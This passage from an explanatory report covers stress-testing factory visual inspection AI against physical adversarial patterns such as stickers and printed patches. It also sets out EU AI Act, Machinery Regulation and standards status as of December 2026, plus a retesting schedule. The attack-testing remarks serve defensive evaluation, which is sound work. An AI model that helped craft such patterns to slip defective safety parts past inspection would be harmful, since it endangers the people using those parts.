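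The narrow range is less reassuring at an inspection station than on a road, because the fixture puts every part where the attacker expects it. The team should test at the station's exact camera positions and with parts at the edges of the fixture's tolerance, in case a pattern that fails in the nominal position works 2 millimetres away. Rendered scenes could help choose which patterns to print, but they can't yet replace the printed test, since Yuan and Zhang studied flat patches on mostly static scenes and did not include machined metal, engraving or changing lamps.

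### What the law and standards require

The robustness and cybersecurity requirements in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems. An inspection system could count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, but only if EU product law covers the product and requires an outside body to assess it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control. The definition still covers AI whose failure would endanger health and safety.

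A station that checks the paint on a toaster is therefore outside the high-risk rules. A station that looks for cracks in brake parts is harder to classify, because its failure could injure someone, but the definition covers "a component of a product or of an AI system", and the station stays in the factory when the product leaves. The amendment doesn't address this directly, so a manufacturer of safety-critical parts needs legal advice.

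Where the high-risk rules do apply, they address poor robustness and vulnerability to attacks by third parties. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a readable copy of the amendment to the AI Act. Under the amendment, a high-risk system that falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and meets certain conditions there also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. A factory could not learn from that status how many parts with stickers get through inspection.

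The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), protects people from dangerous machines. A station with a motorised fixture will usually count as machinery, so its manufacturer has to make it safe for operators. That duty does not cover whether the station passes a scratched needle. The regulation also requires reliable control systems and protection against corruption. Industry groups asked the EU to delay these requirements in CEMA's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026). According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, they wanted a delay until 11 December 2027. The July amendment to the regulation did not grant it.

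The same amendment removed most of the AI Act's direct requirements for AI in machinery. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. The table shows the legal position in early December 2026.

| Rule or standard | Status |
|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| AI requirements to be added to it | Must apply by 2 August 2028 |
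| AI Act rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | Apply from 2 August 2028 |
| prEN 18282, cybersecurity of high-risk AI | Draft; publication planned for January 2027 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3, statistical tests of robustness | Draft; voting has closed |

CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard *prEN 18282* is the closest to the subject. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* summarises it as including measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples. Another European standard, prEN 18281, on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision, is in development, according to Luxembourg's Portail Qualité.

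ISO's work is more general. ISO has published an overview of methods (ISO, 2021) and a standard on mathematical proofs of robustness (ISO, 2023), and it still lists a further draft as under development. The draft requires developers to test each disturbance separately where possible and then in meaningful combinations, which suits a station where dirt, a dim lamp and a sticker may occur together. But its short clause on adversarial robustness covers only errors under a fixed maximum change to the input, measured with digital attacks such as PGD. The clause sets no sample sizes and does not require a factory to test parts with stickers on them.

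### When to test again

A test result applies to the station as it was when tested. Under ISO's draft, a re-evaluation must repeat the original checks and record how the system and its conditions have changed. The draft also covers changes in hardware or numerical precision, which a factory might overlook when it moves a model to a smaller computer.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New lamp, filter, lens or camera | Controls and attacked parts, with patterns redesigned for the new images |
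| Retrained model, new threshold or new fusion rule | Stored images first, then the round with informed attackers |
| Same model on new hardware or in compressed form | Stored images, comparing each verdict with the old one |
| New supplier, material or coating | Threat model, then the full procedure |
| Fixture moved or reference target out of range | Unaltered parts and controls, then attacked parts if the results differ |
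| New published attack, or an altered part found in production | The round with informed attackers |

The factory shouldn't wait for a legal requirement before retesting the station. Under the Machinery Regulation, a modification is "substantial" only if it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and also requires new protective measures. A new lens would rarely qualify, although it changes every image the model receives.

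A small regular test is worthwhile even if nothing changes. If 60 fresh parts are tested each quarter and none escape, the upper limit on the tested attack's success rate falls from 4.9 percent after the first quarter to about 1.2 percent after a year.
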